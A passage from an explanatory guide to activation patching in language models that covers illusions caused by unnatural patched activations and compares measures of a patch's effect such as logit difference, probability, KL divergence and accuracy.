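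Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is:

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though it could affect the output if it changed.

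We can now patch along a direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in the first unit between the two runs determines the size of the change, and the second unit carries that change to the output. The patch therefore appears to show where the network stores its input, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged.

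Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that encodes the order of the names in an IOI prompt. Patching the best direction lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching all the MLP's hidden activations increased it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. That part cannot affect the output by itself, so removing it should barely change the effect of patching a genuine mechanism, but the effect fell to 13.5%. When they ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect only fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

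Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that unnatural activations are a wider problem. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Patching a whole component carries a similar risk, because two natural outputs can form a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues also measured the effects of three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

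The unnatural part of a patched activation does not undermine a claim about the model's overall computation if it does not affect later layers. But if it activates a hidden pathway, the patch is poor evidence about the model's normal mechanism, even when it produces exactly the expected answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) tested how well researchers can tell these cases apart. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts but can activate when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

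On a task about pronoun gender, two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying which successful patches relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen instead repeat the patched run while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer falls by more than a typical preference, they conclude that the patch relied on unusual activity.

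This test flagged no successful full patches in the unmodified models. These patches replaced the entire residual stream at one position, so the result doesn't directly cover patches to single heads. Among successes that relied on planted pathways, the test detected 80–94% when the pathways used new neurons or drove existing ones outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The absence of flagged patches is therefore good evidence against reliance on neurons outside their normal range, but almost no evidence against reliance on unnatural combinations.

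Directions found by optimisation deserve more suspicion. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway. In 81–100% of the search's successes on the gender task, most of the effect came from those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut this share to under 5%.

Liu and Chen also found possible cases in Qwen2.5-7B, a model without planted pathways. They barred the search from the direction it would normally find and from one or four of the main directions of variation. The test then flagged about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement. They call these candidates rather than confirmed cases because restricting neurons can itself cause later layers to compensate.

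## Choosing how to measure the effect

A patch changes the scores of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and the experimenter must reduce these changes to a single number. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a poor choice of measure can mislead, especially in exploratory patching, where the aim is to credit each component for its partial contribution. They expect the choice to matter less in confirmatory patching, because the answer is close to a yes or no and all reasonable measures should agree.

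### Six measures and a recovery score

The table defines the main options for the IOI prompt, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John".

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) |
| Single logit | logit(Mary) |
| Probability | P(Mary), the exponential of logit(Mary) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all logits |
| Log probability | log P(Mary), which equals logit(Mary) minus the log of that same sum |
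| Rank or accuracy | The position of "Mary" among all tokens, or whether it comes first |
| KL divergence | The sum over all tokens of P(clean) × log(P(clean) / P(patched)) |

The first five measures concern particular answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's entire output with the clean run's and is zero only if the two are identical.

An experimenter can also measure the effect on a quantity inside the model. For example, to find the heads that affect where a name mover head attends, they can patch earlier components and record the name mover's attention to "Mary".

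Raw changes are hard to compare between prompts, so researchers usually rescale them:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score is 0 when the patched run matches the corrupted run and 1 when it matches the clean run. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a denoising patch that brings it to +2 recovers 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%. In noising, the same formula gives the share of the behaviour that remains. Scores can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots the clean run, or fall below 0 if it makes a corrupted run worse.

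Dividing by the wrong quantity can distort the results. Zhang and Nanda examined a measure from earlier work on arithmetic that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. After token replacement, that probability is usually tiny. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a value of 9, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives only 1. The measure produced extremely sharp peaks, mainly because the denominator was so small.

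### Why Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most

The components' contributions to the logit difference roughly add up, because the final residual stream is the sum of their outputs and the logits are a linear function of it, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" whatever the other components do, but the effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how likely "Mary" already was.

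To see how large this distortion can be, suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The probability of "Mary" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference)). The table shows how this probability changes when a component adds 2 to the logit difference from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Change in P(Mary) | Change in log P(Mary) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | +10 percentage points | +1.89 | Still John |
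| −1 to +1 | +46 percentage points | +1.00 | Changes to Mary |
| +4 to +6 | +1.6 percentage points | +0.02 | Still Mary |

The component does the same thing in every row. Measured by probability, it looks about 30 times as important in the second row as in the third, and accuracy changes only in the second. Log probability works well while the right answer is unlikely, but saturates once that answer is the model's top guess.

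The guide's plot from GPT-2 medium shows the same distortions in a real network. The prompt is "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and each line traces one measure across the layers. The rank of the right answer changes sharply near layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last competing tokens, but is insensitive to the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference becomes a steep jump in probability. Log probability flattens after layer 17 and probability after layer 18, although the model's confidence can still grow. An experimenter who looked only at probability might conclude that a single layer produced most of the effect.

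Logit difference also lets the experimenter exclude effects that are irrelevant to the question. A head that raises the logits of all names by 3 makes "Mary" more probable but leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. (A difference in log probabilities gives the same number, since the normalizing term cancels out.) *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes that a study comparing correct and incorrect verb forms doesn't have to explain heads that affect both equally. But a researcher who wants to know why the model predicts a name at all needs a different measure.

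The additive picture doesn't always hold. A component doesn't add a fixed amount if its output depends on the current logit difference or if it triggers a backup head.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure matters. They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The evidence that the last token is special for factual recall therefore depends considerably on the measure.

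Measuring probability also revealed fewer components. In one experiment, a four-layer model completed the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument. After token replacement, logit difference flagged seven combinations of head and token position, while probability flagged two. Those two heads move the argument's name directly to the end of the prompt, so measuring probability revealed the last step but may have missed earlier ones.

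### Broken models that look half repaired

The main flaw of logit difference is that it rises both when a patch raises the right answer's logit and when it lowers the wrong one's. In a corrupted run the model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately also tends to increase the logit difference.

Suppose again that the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and that a patch breaks the model so that it gives every token the same logit. The logit difference is then 0, and the recovery score is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50%. A component unrelated to the task would appear to restore half of the behaviour. In noising, the same kind of damage would look like the loss of half of the behaviour.

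Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately. Suppose only two answers are likely, and the corrupted run gives the right one, "Mary", a probability of 1.8%, or a log probability of about −4. If a patch breaks the model so that it spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the log probability of "Mary" falls to about −10.8. The right answer has become much less likely, so the patch hasn't restored anything.

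Thavarasa and Sukumar automate a similar check in their August 2026 paper on conditional rules. They count a patch as having changed the answer from "dog" to "cat" only if the two words together keep at least 30% of the probability. Under this rule, control patches using random vectors of matching length changed the answer in only about 2% of cases, so the much higher rates for their real patches are unlikely to be due to general damage.

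Thavarasa and Sukumar apply the gate to changes of answer but not to their recovery score, so the 50% error can still affect that score. A patch that leaves 16% on "cat" and 15% on "dog" would also pass the gate, even though most of the probability has moved to other words. It makes sense to report the two words' combined probability next to the recovery score instead of relying on a cut-off alone.

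### What a single logit can and cannot control for

Measuring only the logit of the right answer avoids the saturation of log probability and often gives similar results. But logits have an arbitrary baseline, so adding 1 to all of them raises this measure by 1 without changing the probabilities.

The guide is inconsistent about the single logit. It says in its summary table that the single logit, like logit difference, can measure "John" against "Mary" independently of the probability of a name, but it warns in the text that the single logit can pick up components that contribute to many logits. The warning is right, because a head that raises the logit of every name by 3 also raises the logit of "Mary" by 3 without favoring it over "John".

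Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the average logit at zero, which TransformerLens does by default. This removes a contribution shared by all tokens but not one shared by all names. If 500 of 50,000 tokens are names, raising each name's logit by 3 raises the average by only 0.03, so the logit for "Mary" still rises by 2.97 after centring.

Questions with more than two options need a broader comparison. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the correct option's logit relative to the average over all four options. This captures components that support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits, which measuring only the correct option's logit would miss.

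### Negative components

Negative heads lower the score of the correct answer, so noising them improves performance. This makes it difficult to judge whether a circuit is complete. Suppose a model's positive heads together add 8 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 4, for a total of 4. A proposed circuit with half of the positive contribution and no negative heads also scores 4, so its recovery is 100% although it is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

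Measuring the effect by probability can miss these heads altogether. The IOI circuit has two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and denoised one head at a time, they detected both heads using logit difference but missed L11H10 using probability. The corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, but a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected.

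With noise instead of token replacement, the corrupted run gave the answer a probability of 0.13. This left more room for a fall, and both negative heads were detectable using probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they could detect the heads using logit difference but not probability. For this reason, they recommend avoiding probability as a measure. However, the problem is specific to denoising from a low starting point. In a clean run where "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, noising a negative head could still visibly raise that probability.

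### KL divergence and its cost

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which Heimersheim co-wrote, proposes judging circuits by KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the full model's output, whether it helps or harms the right answer. When an early version of the paper's method searched for an IOI circuit with a high logit difference, the candidates' logit differences ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the reference value was 3.55. Searching for a higher logit difference does not reward keeping negative heads. KL divergence would count a logit difference of 5.0 as an error.

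KL divergence also prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling out. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its average logit difference is still perfect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* raises this concern about the original score for the IOI circuit. KL divergence is positive on every prompt where the outputs differ, so these errors still show up in its average.

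Conmy and colleagues' main method, which removes connections one at a time, recovered the known IOI circuit much better with KL divergence than with logit difference. The scores were 0.87 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the circuit found by hand. With a method close to attribution patching, logit difference scored higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.79 for KL divergence. They still consider KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried.

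But KL divergence does not reliably detect negative heads. Conmy and colleagues recovered them with it only when they kept even connections with very small effects. Zhang and Nanda found both negative name movers with KL divergence when they corrupted the second "John", but neither when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". Logit difference detected both heads in each case. In the example with half a circuit, KL divergence would also be zero if "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, because equal logit differences would then mean equal probabilities.

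A drawback of comparing whole outputs is that many of the changes are unrelated to the task. If a patch makes the model more likely to continue with "the" instead of a name, KL divergence reflects the change even if the probability of "Mary" relative to "John" is the same.

Computers can also miscalculate the KL divergence. Wu and colleagues obtained infinite values for Pythia-160M because some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Otherwise, they reached the same conclusions as with logit or probability differences. Rounding can also produce negative values, which are mathematically impossible. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines this problem in a library for finding circuits.

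### Accuracy, and how much a circuit should recover

Accuracy is a poor metric for exploratory work because most components move the model only part of the way to the right answer. Suppose the logit difference is −4 and denoising each of three heads would add 1.5. Denoising any one head leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy shows no effect, although denoising all three raises the logit difference to +0.5 and makes the answer right. If the logit difference had started at −1, denoising any one head would have corrected the answer, and accuracy would have shown a full effect for each.

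Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy a good measure for confirmatory patching, where the experimenter often wants to know whether the model answers correctly. They still recommend computing several measures for every experiment, since calculating another score takes far less compute than running the model. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any single measure, and when the measures conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference.

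A confirmatory test also needs a standard for success. The whole model would pass any such test, so a recovery score means little without the size of the circuit. In the guide's example, recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. For interpretability, aiming for about 90% may be better than trying to capture every contribution. It is therefore useful to plot the best performance available at each circuit size.

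*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, turns this curve into two scores. Let *f*(*k*) be the share of the model's performance that a circuit of relative size *k* recovers:

- performance ratio = area under *f*(*k*) from *k* = 0 to 1 (higher is better)
- circuit–model distance = area between *f*(*k*) and 1 (lower is better)

The two scores differ for circuits that leave out negative components. In the example above, a circuit with all the positive heads and none of the negative ones has a logit difference of 8, so *f* is 2. This is a good result by the performance ratio, but as bad as recovering nothing by the distance. Testing many circuit sizes also helps to expose the incomplete circuit that happened to score 100%. Its score rises to 200% as the missing positive heads are added, and returns to 100% only when the negative heads are added too.

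*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used these scores, suggests using the performance ratio to find what makes a model do well at a task. The distance suits attempts to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour, and negative heads matter for this second purpose.

### Answers longer than one token

All these measures apply most naturally to a single next token, so researchers often redesign a task to fit. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question about an image because the answer then depends on one token. For country names that take several tokens, Zhang and colleagues score only the first. That works as long as the first tokens differ, but "United States" and "United Kingdom" typically both start with the token "United", so their logit difference would be zero.

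No such shortcut exists for the style or tone of a long reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compare the probabilities of two complete responses instead. For one of their tasks, they give a model a question with the instruction to respond in prose, then the same question with the instruction to respond in verse, and save both responses. They rerun the prose prompt with one attention head patched from the verse run and compute:

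score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Measuring it doesn't require the model to write anything new during the patched run or anyone to judge whether a reply sounds like verse. The heads with the highest scores are the candidates for carrying the style instruction.

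To test the ranking, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues altered the top-ranked heads and checked whether the model's replies changed as intended. They tested verse, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each reply showed the intended change and was still fluent and relevant. The average success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by classifiers trained on their activations, and 27% for random heads. Attribution patching also reached 40%, with much less computation. Ranking heads by zeroing them gave 26%, no better than choosing them at random.

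These averages include many weak settings. With well-chosen settings, the method usually succeeded at least 80% of the time while altering at most 5% of heads. However, successful steering is indirect evidence about which heads the model normally uses. For sycophancy, altering a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time on the original prompts, so success on that task is weak evidence that the ranking was right. Verse is a better test because far fewer combinations of heads and settings worked.

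The score also has the main flaw of logit difference. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and the unpatched model gives the prose response a log probability of −40 and the verse response −200. The score starts at −160. If a patch breaks the model so that 50,000 tokens are equally likely at each position, both log probabilities fall to about −1,080 and the score rises to 0. Checking the log probability of the verse response separately would reveal the damage, just as it does for "Mary".
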